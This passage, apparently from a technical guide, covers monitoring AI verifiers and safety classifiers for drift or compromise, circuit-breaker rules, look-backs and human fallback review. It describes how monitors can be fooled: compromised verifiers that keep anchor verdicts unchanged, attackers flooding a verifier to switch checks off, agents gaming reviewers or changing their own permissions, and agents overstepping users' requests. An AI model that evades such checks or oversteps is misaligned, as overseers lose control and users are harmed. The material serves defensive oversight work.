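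Li also ran the same anchor results through two other detectors. The rolling 5% z-test from the previous section raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged summary streams and 75% of unchanged answer streams. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, raised false alarms on only 8% and 3%, but it detected the new Gemini version in 8% and 40% of runs.

### What an anchor alarm leaves open

Li's single-author preprint simulates its streams from stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live model's scores often vary between calls, which would make small changes harder to detect.

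The main alarm also responds only to falling scores. The new Gemini version was mostly more lenient, so it was unlikely to set off that alarm. The absence of wrong "system" verdicts in that test is therefore only weak evidence for the guard window, and the test with strict instructions is much stronger evidence.

A "system" verdict can have causes outside the product. Li sends the anchors straight to the judge, so a faulty file converter could lower the scores of real work without affecting the anchors. A harder mix of questions within one topic could do the same. The method also assumes that the human labels stay valid, and Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

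For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the average gap can hide a serious decline. Before rescaling, accepting a bad anchor gives a gap of +1 and rejecting a good one gives −1. If both errors become more common by the same amount, the increases cancel out in the average. This is another reason to tally known-bad and known-good items separately.

Averages can mislead with graded scores too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new Qwen model was mainly more lenient. The new Gemma model was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its comments still described each proposal individually. Its average score had risen, so an operator who looked only at the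 average might have thought it was just more lenient.

Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls on anchor items before a new judge goes live. The operator first checks whether the scores have bunched together. If they have, the new judge should not be used. If the ranking of the items has changed, the operator can keep the old judge or have the new one rescore everything. Adjusting the scores is enough only if they have all moved in the same direction and kept their order.

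An alarm also doesn't mean the verifier has got worse. The new Qwen and Gemma models both separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than their predecessors did. A shift on the anchors also doesn't always carry over to real work. The new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals, where the difference could have been chance.

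### Fresh human labels at Netflix and Meta

Continuing to label real items can reveal new kinds of work or new standards, which frozen labels cannot. Netflix uses a model judge to screen short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly check on about 300 of these explanations, including some the judge rejected. At least three people rate each one, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

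The team compares the judge and each human rater with the majority. The team measures the judge's catch rate, the share of good explanations it accepts, and how often it rejects bad ones for the right reason. An alert goes out if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of these three measures.

This threshold adjusts to the difficulty of the week's items. If three raters score 95%, 93% and 91%, the judge needs at least 89%. If they score 95%, 85% and 75%, it needs only 65%. The lower threshold is fair if the items were hard, but if the raters were careless, it could hide a real decline in the judge.

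Kong and colleagues apply the test separately to new titles, where changes in the catalogue appear first. An alert triggers retuning of the judge's instructions. A person must review the new instructions before they take effect, and the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to revert. No alert occurred during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so the retuning process has not yet been shown to work in live use.

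They also treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing the explanations has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so this inference is safe only if the weekly human check shows that the judge has not changed.

At Meta, AI agents answer customers on behalf of businesses, and a set of model judges looks for failures in the conversations. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) explains that a judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, another reviewer decides, and top annotators audit some of those decisions.

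Their main measure of how well the judge detects failures is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, *c* − *f*, which also appears in the correction formula in the previous section. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that rejects at random. The first such audit, done after the judges had been in use for more than a year, gave −0.022 for failures caused by the agent's own limitations. The judges were no better than chance at detecting these failures, although every component had looked acceptable on its own. By the last reported audit, the figure had risen to 0.550.

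If the measure falls too far, the team investigates both the judge and the human raters. Meta tests the raters with unannounced items in their normal queue and tests new releases of the judge on a separate fixed set. After such investigations, detection of failed conversations rose from 58% to 80% on one product, and detection of cases where the business had not supplied the necessary information rose from 24% to 81% on another. Luo and Gao count both as improvements in the human review process, which the team might have missed if it had investigated only the judge.

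Later in the audit, the raters' labels all matched the auditors' labels. Luo and Gao conclude that the raters' accuracy could no longer be measured, not that it had become perfect. One possible reason for the agreement is that auditors had begun to confirm the labels they were shown.

Both papers come from employees of the companies concerned. At Meta, the guidelines, the judge and the raters' training all changed during the same period, so the figures do not show which change helped.

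### How drift and compromise look in the data

Drift tends to produce small shifts in many places. In Li's study, for example, the new version of Gemini gave slightly higher average scores on eight of the nine qualities measured across the two datasets. A compromise is more likely to cause many errors in the class that matters to the attacker and none elsewhere.

The total number of misses may not distinguish a changed verifier from a changed stream. Suppose an operator has 200 known-bad anchors, 20 in each of ten classes, and the verifier normally catches 95% of them.

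| State of the verifier | Expected misses in each of the first nine classes | Expected misses in the tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Drift lowers the catch rate to 85.5% in every class | 2.9 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Compromise lets the whole tenth class through | 1 | 20 | 29 |

If the operator had no anchors from the tenth class, the compromised verifier would miss nine of 180 anchors and still appear to have a 95% catch rate. Adding anchors from the other nine classes would make that misleading figure more precise. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) reports a related result from exploratory tests of several model versions, where tests for specific risks found declines that did not show in the overall scores.

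The affected class may be narrower than any the operator has thought of, such as invoices from one supplier. Matched pairs can help to find it. The operator puts the same obvious error into two otherwise identical invoices with different supplier names. If the verifier repeatedly approves the error under only one of the names, the name is affecting the verdict. (An attacker who recognises the anchors can leave those verdicts unchanged, which a later section discusses.)

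These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. Drift can be narrow, as when Zhang and Yang's new Mistral model largely lost its ability to tell sound proposals from flawed ones but could still distinguish good from bad in a code-review test. A compromise can also be broad. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Public explanations attributed two to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Investigators need access logs and change records to tell such cases apart, because test scores don't show who changed the instructions or why.

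### Finding the cause of an alarm

The team should first read the failed items and their labels, in case a label is wrong. It should also resubmit the items several times, since a model's verdict can vary between runs. If the failures persist, the team should re-score the whole anchor set at once instead of waiting for anchors to come up in the stream.

Comparing old and new scores on the same items requires fewer anchors, because the items are equally difficult both times. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on five pairs of models that graded student essays. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, required about 100 essays.

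The team should also run the anchors on a pinned earlier version of the verifier, which the supplier is supposed to keep unchanged, and use the current software for both versions.

| Earlier version's results | Current version's results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Different | The new model or its instructions |
| Different | Different | The shared software, or an unannounced change to the pinned version |
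| Same as before | Same as before | The stream, the delivery of real work, or a class without anchors |

If only the current version's results differ, the team can run the old model with the new instructions, and the new model with the old ones, to see whether the model or the instructions caused the difference.

A model may change even when its version is pinned. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 36 suspected changes at six of the ten providers. They sent each model a single letter and compared the probabilities it assigned to the next token (a word or part of a word). At one model's prices, this would cost about 14 cents a year. The test can't show what changed or whether the change affects the verifier's verdicts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, compression and new system instructions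 among the possible changes. Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway return the probabilities the test needs.

Earlier versions of a verifier can also disappear. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider cut off access to one of the twelve models between the Portuguese and English rounds of grading. Operators should therefore store the verifier's original verdict and reasons for every anchor and, where the licence allows, keep a copy of the model.

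If the anchors show no change in the verifier, the team can rerun the verifier on a stored sample of last month's real work. If that sample passes at the same rate as before but new work passes less often, either the work or its delivery has changed. Comparing pass rates within each type of work separates a decline in quality from a change in the mix. In the invoice example, domestic invoices still pass at 99% and foreign ones at 90%, so the mix explains the whole fall.

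To check whether human standards have changed, reviewers can relabel some of the anchors without seeing the old labels. If they reject items that people accepted a year ago, the standard may have changed, or the new reviewers may be stricter. Including some of the original reviewers helps distinguish the two. If the standard has changed, the team needs to relabel the anchors and measure a new baseline before using them to monitor the verifier again.

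## What happens when the breaker trips

Finding the cause of an alarm can take days, and real work keeps arriving in the meantime. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens to new work, which earlier approvals to re-check, and what the verifier must achieve before it can approve work on its own again.

### Closed, open and half-open

Michael Nygard popularised the software circuit breaker in his book *Release It*. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes a program that calls a service on another machine. If the service stops responding, callers pile up waiting for it and can bring down other systems. As in an electrical circuit, calls go through while the breaker is closed. After perhaps five failed calls in a row, the breaker opens and returns an error at once without contacting the service. After a set interval, it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The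 breaker closes if that call succeeds; otherwise, the wait starts again.

| State | Calls to a failing service | Real work under a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Go through normally | The verifier approves alone |
| Open | Fail at once | People decide, and the verifier's approvals have no effect |
| Half-open | A few go through as a trial | The verifier gives verdicts, and people confirm them before they take effect |

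One trial call is informative for a dead service, because its failures are visible, but one correct verdict is weak evidence that a verifier has recovered. A verifier that approves a bad item returns a normal-looking answer, and one whose catch rate has fallen to 80% will still usually catch the next planted item. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* allows a limited number of trial requests and reopens the breaker if any of them fails. That rule would be too strict for most planted items, since even a healthy verifier misses some.

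A timer is suitable for closing the breaker only when the verifier has stopped returning verdicts, for example because it is overloaded. An overloaded service may recover when callers stop sending requests, but if a supplier has replaced the model behind a verifier, the new model will be just as lenient tomorrow. Fowler suggests separate thresholds for different errors, such as ten for timeouts and three for failed connections. Similarly, an operator can let the breaker close automatically after missing verdicts but require a person to close it after wrong ones.

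### What to hold

When the breaker trips, some items are waiting for a verdict and others have been approved but have not yet taken effect, such as a payment due to go out that night or merged code that nobody has deployed. The approved items are easy to forget, but holding them takes much less work than reversing them later.

The kind of error determines which verdicts to suspend. If the verifier has been approving known-bad items, its approvals are suspect, but its rejections are probably about as reliable as before and can stand. The verifier should keep judging everything in the background, including planted items, because the team needs those verdicts to find the fault and decide when to close the breaker.

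If only one class of planted error sets off the alarm, the operator may want to suspend approval for that class alone. But nobody knows which code changes contain a leaked password, for example, until someone finds it. A partial suspension therefore has to depend on something visible before the review, such as the supplier, the file type or the amount of money. If the verifier misses errors only in foreign invoices, and these make up 10% of 1,000 daily items, people have to review 100 items a day instead of 1,000. At five minutes each, that takes about eight hours instead of 83.

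Suspending the whole stream is safer if the team suspects a compromise, because the attacker may have affected classes that the planted items don't cover. It is also the better response to a missed tripwire item, because a verifier that approves something obviously bad could be failing in any class.

### Stopping the work or letting it through

An operator without enough reviewers can stop the work until people are free, or let it through. Security engineers call letting it through "failing open", which is confusing here because an open breaker blocks automatic approval. The table uses the running example of 1,000 items a day, ten of them bad, and assumes for simplicity that people catch every bad item they review.

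| Policy for one day | Bad items that take effect | Good items held up |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy verifier approves (95% catch rate) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Degraded verifier approves (80% catch rate) | 2 | 5 |
| Everything passes unchecked | 10 | 0 |
| Everything waits for people | 0 | 990 |

Letting everything through admits five times as many bad items as leaving the degraded verifier in charge, so it makes sense only if the verifier returns no verdicts or rejects so much good work that its verdicts are useless. Stopping everything blocks two more bad items than the degraded verifier does, but delays about 985 more good ones. It is worthwhile if one bad item does more harm than delaying about 500 good ones.

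Payments, deletions and messages that could reveal credentials usually meet that test, because nobody can reliably undo them. Letting work through is defensible when mistakes are easy to reverse, or when another independent check takes place before they can do harm. The operator can also hold some work and let the rest through. Fowler's examples are a credit card authorisation, which can wait in a queue, and a display, which can show slightly old data while the source is down. In a code pipeline, documentation changes could go through, marked for later review, while changes to the payment system wait.

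Attackers are another reason to stop the work when the breaker trips. Anyone who can trip the breaker, perhaps by flooding the verifier until it times out, can switch off the checking if a trip lets everything through, but can only cause a delay if a trip stops the work.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict, and can end the agent's turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict.

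### Looking back at earlier verdicts

Federal rules in the United States require a clinical laboratory to have acceptable control results before it reports patient results (Title 42, part 493, reproduced in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*). If a control fails, section 493.1282(b)(2) requires the laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run and "since the last acceptable test run" to find out whether the fault affected them. The accompanying federal guidance adds that the laboratory must find and correct the cause before it resumes testing.

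*Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* describes the procedure in practice:

1. Staff measure a fresh vial of the control material, in case the old one had evaporated or spoiled. Measuring the old vial again is not enough, because the second result will often fall within the limits by chance.
2. If the fresh vial also fails, they stop testing patients or stop releasing results.
3. They find and correct the cause, then run the control again.
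4. They retest patient samples, starting with the most recent and working backwards in batches of ten, until a whole batch needs no correction.
5. They correct the reports that were wrong by a medically important amount. If a sample no longer exists, they issue a report stating that the result is invalid.

An operator can follow most of this procedure but should suspend approvals before checking the failed item, since a brief hold does little harm. The operator must also store whatever the verifier saw, because a reviewer cannot re-check an approved request if the files it referred to have changed.

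Working backwards in tens, however, does not suit a verifier. A badly calibrated analyser can distort every sample, so ten correct results suggest that staff have reached the period before the fault, but a verifier with an 80% catch rate wrongly approves only two in 1,000 items on the example stream. Ten consecutive decisions therefore have a 98% chance of containing no wrong approval, and the search would usually end after one batch even if the verifier had been failing for a week. Sten Westgard (2023), in *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*, calls ten a rule of thumb even for laboratories.

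The planted results give a better starting date. A single catch does not show that the verifier was still sound, because a degraded verifier also catches most items. With a CUSUM, the running score from the section on thresholds, the best estimate of when the decline began is the last time the score was zero. The true date may be earlier, because a degraded verifier can catch its first few planted items and keep the score at zero. The operator should go back somewhat further than the estimate, or to a change of model or instructions shortly before it.

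Once the verifier is repaired, it can re-check the approvals it made while degraded, and people can read only the ones it now rejects. At a CUSUM threshold of ln 1,000, the verifier makes an average of about 2,350 real decisions between the fall in its catch rate to 80% and the trip. About 2,320 of these are approvals, and roughly five are wrong. Reading them all would take people more than 190 hours. Suppose the team restores the catch rate to 95%, and the repaired verifier still catches everything the degraded one caught. If it judges the 2,320 approvals again, it will reject three or four of the five bad items and at most about 12 good ones. People can check these rejections in little more than an hour. The one or two remaining bad items would have passed the verifier even before the fault. If the team suspects a compromise, people or an unrelated model should do the re-checking, at least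 for the affected class.

Laboratories also disagree about how much to repeat. Westgard calls retesting everything the safest response, but notes that many laboratories now process too many samples to do it. Some retest only abnormal results or those close to a medical decision limit. *Internal quality control* calls it inappropriate to repeat the whole run when no other control has failed, although 33% of laboratories in the 2021 survey retested all the day's patient samples. Some laboratories do not look back at earlier results at all. Inspectors quoted in Surveyor Newsletter's *Quality Review, Labs* (2024) found laboratories that had no policy for re-evaluating results after a control failure, and a few that had one but did not follow it.

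### Planting frequency and the size of the look-back

The number of items in a look-back depends mainly on how often the operator plants items. *Patient risk*, by Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams, describes one laboratory that tests 300 patient specimens between control checks and two that test 50. The first laboratory could bring its risk into line with the others by checking every four hours instead of every 24. The federal minimum for most tests is one set of controls on each day of testing, however many patients the laboratory serves, so a busy laboratory that does only the minimum has a large look-back.

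The same holds for a verifier. The middle column below assumes that the verifier fails completely and misses the next tripwire item. The right-hand column assumes a fall from 95% to 80% and a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1,000. Both columns assume that the operator plants items of the relevant kind at even intervals.

| Items planted per 1,000 real decisions | Decisions to re-check after a missed tripwire item | Average decisions between a fall to 80% and the trip |
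|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 9,400 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,350 |
| 100 | 10 | 470 |

With random timing, the average in the middle column roughly doubles, because a failure is more likely to begin in a long gap between planted items than in a short one.

An operator can avoid some look-backs by releasing approvals in batches. Westgard explains that laboratories used to hold a batch of patient results until the controls at both ends had passed, whereas most now release results continuously. A verifier's approvals could also be held until it gives the right verdict on the next tripwire item. With 1,000 decisions spread evenly over a day and a tripwire item every 50, each approval would be held for at most about 72 minutes. Holding approvals this way prevents harm only from failures that a single tripwire item can reveal, since a CUSUM needs many more items to detect a subtler decline.

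### The fallback rules in Claude Code and Codex

Two widely used coding agents have a rule that automatically takes approval away from a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. The user cannot change these limits, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in question.

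OpenAI calls the equivalent in Codex a circuit breaker. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. OpenAI introduced the rule to discourage Codex from trying to game the reviewer.

Both rules count the verifier's rejections rather than its errors, which fits their purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its rule as a backstop against an overeager or compromised agent that keeps pushing for something the user would not want. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. So the rule can indicate either a misbehaving agent or an overly strict classifier.

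But the fallback becomes less likely to trigger as the classifier becomes more lenient. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If an agent attempts three such actions in a row and the classifier judges each independently, there is a 57% chance that it blocks all three and triggers the fallback. At a 60% miss rate, that chance would fall to 6%, and a classifier that approved everything would never trigger the fallback. Real attempts in a row tend to resemble each other, so the exact figures would differ, but the chance would still fall as the miss rate rose. To detect leniency, the operator would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many the classifier approved, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

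The fallback also works only if someone is there to answer the prompt, but Claude Code can run unattended. In Anthropic's earlier account, the software ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it blocks the action but lets the agent continue.

### When to close the breaker again

One approval from the user is enough to resume auto mode, because it settles a dispute about one action. But after a verifier has failed on planted items, the operator needs evidence that it works again. A common standard is to require enough catches in a row to rule out a catch rate below 95% with 95% confidence, which takes 59 by the exact calculation behind the rule of three.

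This criterion is strict. The verifier in the running example normally catches 95% of planted items, so even after a perfect repair it would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Testing until it caught 59 in a row would take about 390 items on average. The criterion is reasonable for a verifier that normally catches 99% or more. For other verifiers, the operator can require a lower minimum catch rate or allow some misses.

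| Requirement | Minimum catch rate it supports, with 95% confidence | Chance that a 95% verifier passes | Chance that a 99% verifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 items, no misses | 95% | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 items, at most one miss | 95% | 5.0% | 76% |
| 29 items, no misses | 90% | 23% | 75% |
| 30 items, at most two misses | 80% | 81% | 99.7% |

For the example verifier, the last requirement is the most practical because it usually distinguishes a healthy verifier from one still at 80%. It cannot rule out a smaller decline, which the CUSUM has to detect after the breaker closes.

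The test items should be new to the verifier and to whoever repaired it, and should include enough from the class that caused the trip. The operator also needs to test known-good items. By the same calculation, 59 correct acceptances in a row support a false rejection rate below 5%, and 299 support a rate below 1%.

The team can run these items as a batch in an hour or so instead of waiting three days for them to arrive in the stream. But a batch may bypass the software that delivers real work, so the breaker should next go to half-open, where people confirm the verdicts on real work while planted items arrive by the usual route. If that goes well, the operator can restore automatic approval, starting with low-risk work. The CUSUM restarts from zero.

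Laboratories run controls after a complete change of reagents, major maintenance or the replacement of a critical part, and only then resume testing patients. It is useful to test a verifier in the same way before deploying a new model, new instructions or new software around it, even if the breaker has not tripped.

If the team must find the cause of a trip before closing the breaker, that rule needs an exception for false trips, which have no cause to find. In the example in the section on thresholds, the ln 100 threshold produced four false trips a year alongside two real declines, so two-thirds of the trips were false. The team can record a trip as probably false and close the breaker if the labels are correct, the verifier passes on fresh items, and a comparison with its earlier verdicts shows no change.

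### Repeated trips and overrides

Microsoft advises keeping the breaker open longer each time if the software keeps failing, for example increasing the period from a few seconds to a few minutes, according to chipx86's notes on the pattern. For a verifier, demanding more evidence each time makes more sense. After a second trip, the team might require a longer test or return to an earlier model.

A second trip is stronger evidence when the threshold is higher. At a threshold of ln 100, a healthy verifier has about a 28% chance of a false trip within 30 days of the breaker closing. At ln 1,000, the chance is about 3%, so a trip that soon after a repair strongly suggests that the repair failed.

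Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and that the software log every change of state. For a verifier, anyone who sees something wrong should be able to trip the breaker, since an unnecessary trip only adds some hours of review. Resetting it too early can let bad work through, so only a named person who is not responsible for clearing the queue should be able to do so, and they should give a written reason. Laboratories have a similar rule that the director must approve, sign and date any change to a procedure before staff use it. The same rule for thresholds would stop a busy team from raising the limit as soon as the breaker trips.

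An override should cover as little as possible. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action, but the approval applies to only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy does not allow user overrides. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve a certain category of actions, which includes sending secrets outside the organisation. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If an operator uses an override to close a whole breaker, the override should expire after a few hours so that the exception does not become permanent.

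The evaluated system must not be able to reset the breaker. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal window, because the agent could use them to change its permissions.

### When false trips lead people to disable the breaker

People may switch off a breaker that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users were avoiding routine prompts rather than false trips, but both interrupt work, usually without need.

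Most medical laboratories in Sten Westgard's surveys use the 2*s* rule. A laboratory that monitors 20 substances with two controls each can expect at least one false alarm nearly every time it runs its controls. In the same surveys, 48% of laboratories in 2021 said they never released patient results after a failed control, down from 54% in 2017. Staff who see an alarm in almost every round have little reason to treat each one as serious, though the surveys don't show that false alarms caused the releases.

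Frequent false alarms do not always have this effect. Paxton quotes a specialist whose laboratory accepts a relatively high false rejection rate, and a lot of unnecessary retesting, to find more real errors. This is easier to sustain when each false alarm takes little time and money to resolve.

An operator can reduce the human review caused by false trips with a quick test modelled on the laboratory's fresh vial. As soon as the breaker trips, automatic approvals stop and the verifier judges 30 fresh known-bad items. If it misses no more than two, approvals resume. A healthy verifier passes this test 81% of the time, so most false trips stop approvals for about an hour instead of a day. In the example, the average false trip then requires about 19 hours of human review instead of 83. A verifier whose catch rate has fallen to 80% passes only 4.4% of the time. If two trips in three are false,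 the chance that a verifier that passes has declined to 80% is about 3%.

The operator has to set the size of this test in advance and run it only once per trip. If staff repeat it until the verifier passes, as some laboratories do with failed controls, a verifier at 80% has a 36% chance of passing within ten attempts.

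## Handing decisions back to human approvers

The previous section's policy comparison assumed that people catch every bad item they review. In experiments, people often miss more than half of them. If the human approvers catch fewer bad items than the verifier did, tripping the circuit breaker lets more bad work through.

### Anthropic's test of people and a classifier

The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, described in the first section, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about their responses to the prompts. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of its automatic classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of commands that only one side stopped, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

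| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change with session length.

The commands that the classifier wrongly allowed matter most for a breaker, because people take over to catch what the verifier misses. The testers caught six of those 116 commands, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

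Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in ordinary use, among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

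The 13.6% may not hold for every human reviewer. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the setting was artificial. The testers were also answering prompts that interrupted another task, whereas someone working through a queue of held items has no other task to get back to. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands, which suggests that they read some things carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The classifier has weaknesses too. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that it missed far more on deliberately ambiguous cases than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier.

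### Tests in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Most of them allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the rest.

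Differences in study design probably explain part of the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Yan's sessions were also too short to cause much fatigue, though participants still spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

For another group in the same study, a model handled the harmless-looking actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, but participants still approved them in 142 of 308 cases (46%).

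Experts do not always do better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

### Planted errors in peer review

Journal peer review resembles what happens after a trip more closely than permission prompts do. An editor holds a manuscript until experts have read it, and the experts can take their time. Researchers at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) tested this kind of review with planted errors long before anyone tested model verifiers.

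Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith, the journal's editor at the time, reported in an editorial, *Peer review* (1997), that no reviewer found more than five and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found. One group, which did not know it was part of a study, did no worse than the others.

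Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had little effect. The reviewers also took their time. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that those in the trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript.

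These percentages differ from a verifier's catch rates because a reviewer who finds only three of nine major errors may still correctly reject the paper. In Godlee's experiment, 84% of reviewers found at least one error. But a code change or payment request may contain only one error, and then the reviewer has one chance to notice it. The easiest error to spot in Schroter's papers was biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

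People can do considerably better at a narrow task they practise every day. The airport screeners described earlier found 79% of the real prohibited items that testers carried through their checkpoint.

### When people catch less than the failing verifier

Suppose the verifier in the running example has fallen to an 80% catch rate and the breaker has tripped. Ten real bad items arrive each day, and the degraded verifier alone would let two through. The table shows how many get through once people are involved. The catch rates in the first four rows come from the studies above, so they only illustrate what an operator might find.

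| People's catch rate | Bad items let through if people replace the verifier | Bad items let through if its rejections also stand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 44% (experts checking video ratings) | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Human approvers who replace the verifier have to catch 80% to match it, and only the airport screeners came close. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code also switches to a weaker reviewer when it falls back to manual approval.

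The operator can avoid this loss by keeping the verifier's rejections in force and having people review only its approvals. An item then takes effect only if both approve it, so even careless reviewers cannot lower the catch rate, though they may add very little to it. The last column assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, but Anthropic's results suggest they overlap. Reviewers who caught only 5% of what the verifier missed would stop one extra bad item every ten days.

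Reviewers should not see that the verifier has approved an item. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes how people who oversee automated systems come to trust the output too much and stop forming their own views.

If the verifier has failed completely and approves everything, human reviewers are the only check. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of bad items would stop one or two of the ten. The operator should hold irreversible work until someone has repaired the verifier, unless it knows that its reviewers are much better than that.

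A second model can also catch errors that the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the second check has to come from a different model. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

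Litvak did not test human reviewers on these papers, so the 71% cannot be compared with the BMJ results. The study also did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the best system's 512 comments on ten papers were correct. If a backup model rejects a lot of good work, people have to sort through those rejections.

### How many items people can review

The verifier in the example makes 1,000 decisions a day. If a person needs three minutes for each, instead of the five assumed earlier, the work takes 50 hours a day. That requires about seven full-time reviewers, each reviewing for seven and a half hours. A team of four could review 600 items a day, leaving a backlog that would grow by about 400 a day and reach 2,000 after a five-day repair.

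Even these figures are optimistic. At three minutes an item, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth item after two and a half hours, and Anthropic's testers were catching very little after 50 prompts. Attention may last longer with full reviews than with prompts, but the operator can't assume it lasts all day. If reviewers worked on the queue for only four hours a day, the operator would need 13 of them.

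A short-staffed team can always clear the queue by reading faster, so a queue that empties surprisingly fast may mean that nobody is reading the items. Four people who try to finish all 1,000 items in a day have less than two minutes for each. At eight seconds a decision, the pace of Yan's participants, one person could approve all 1,000 in a little over two hours.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some did because a session could otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt had not given the user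 enough information to decide. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

To solve the second problem, reviewers need to see what an action will change, such as which files it will delete or who will receive a message, and whether anyone can undo it. More time would not make up for missing this information.

### Choosing what people review

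With too few reviewers for the whole stream, the operator has to decide which items they see. The most important are those where a wrong approval would do serious harm that nobody can reverse. Four reviewers have 30 hours a day between them, which they might divide like this:

| Type of work | Items a day | Treatment | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, permanent deletions, messages to outsiders | 100 | Two people review each item separately, for six minutes each | 20 |
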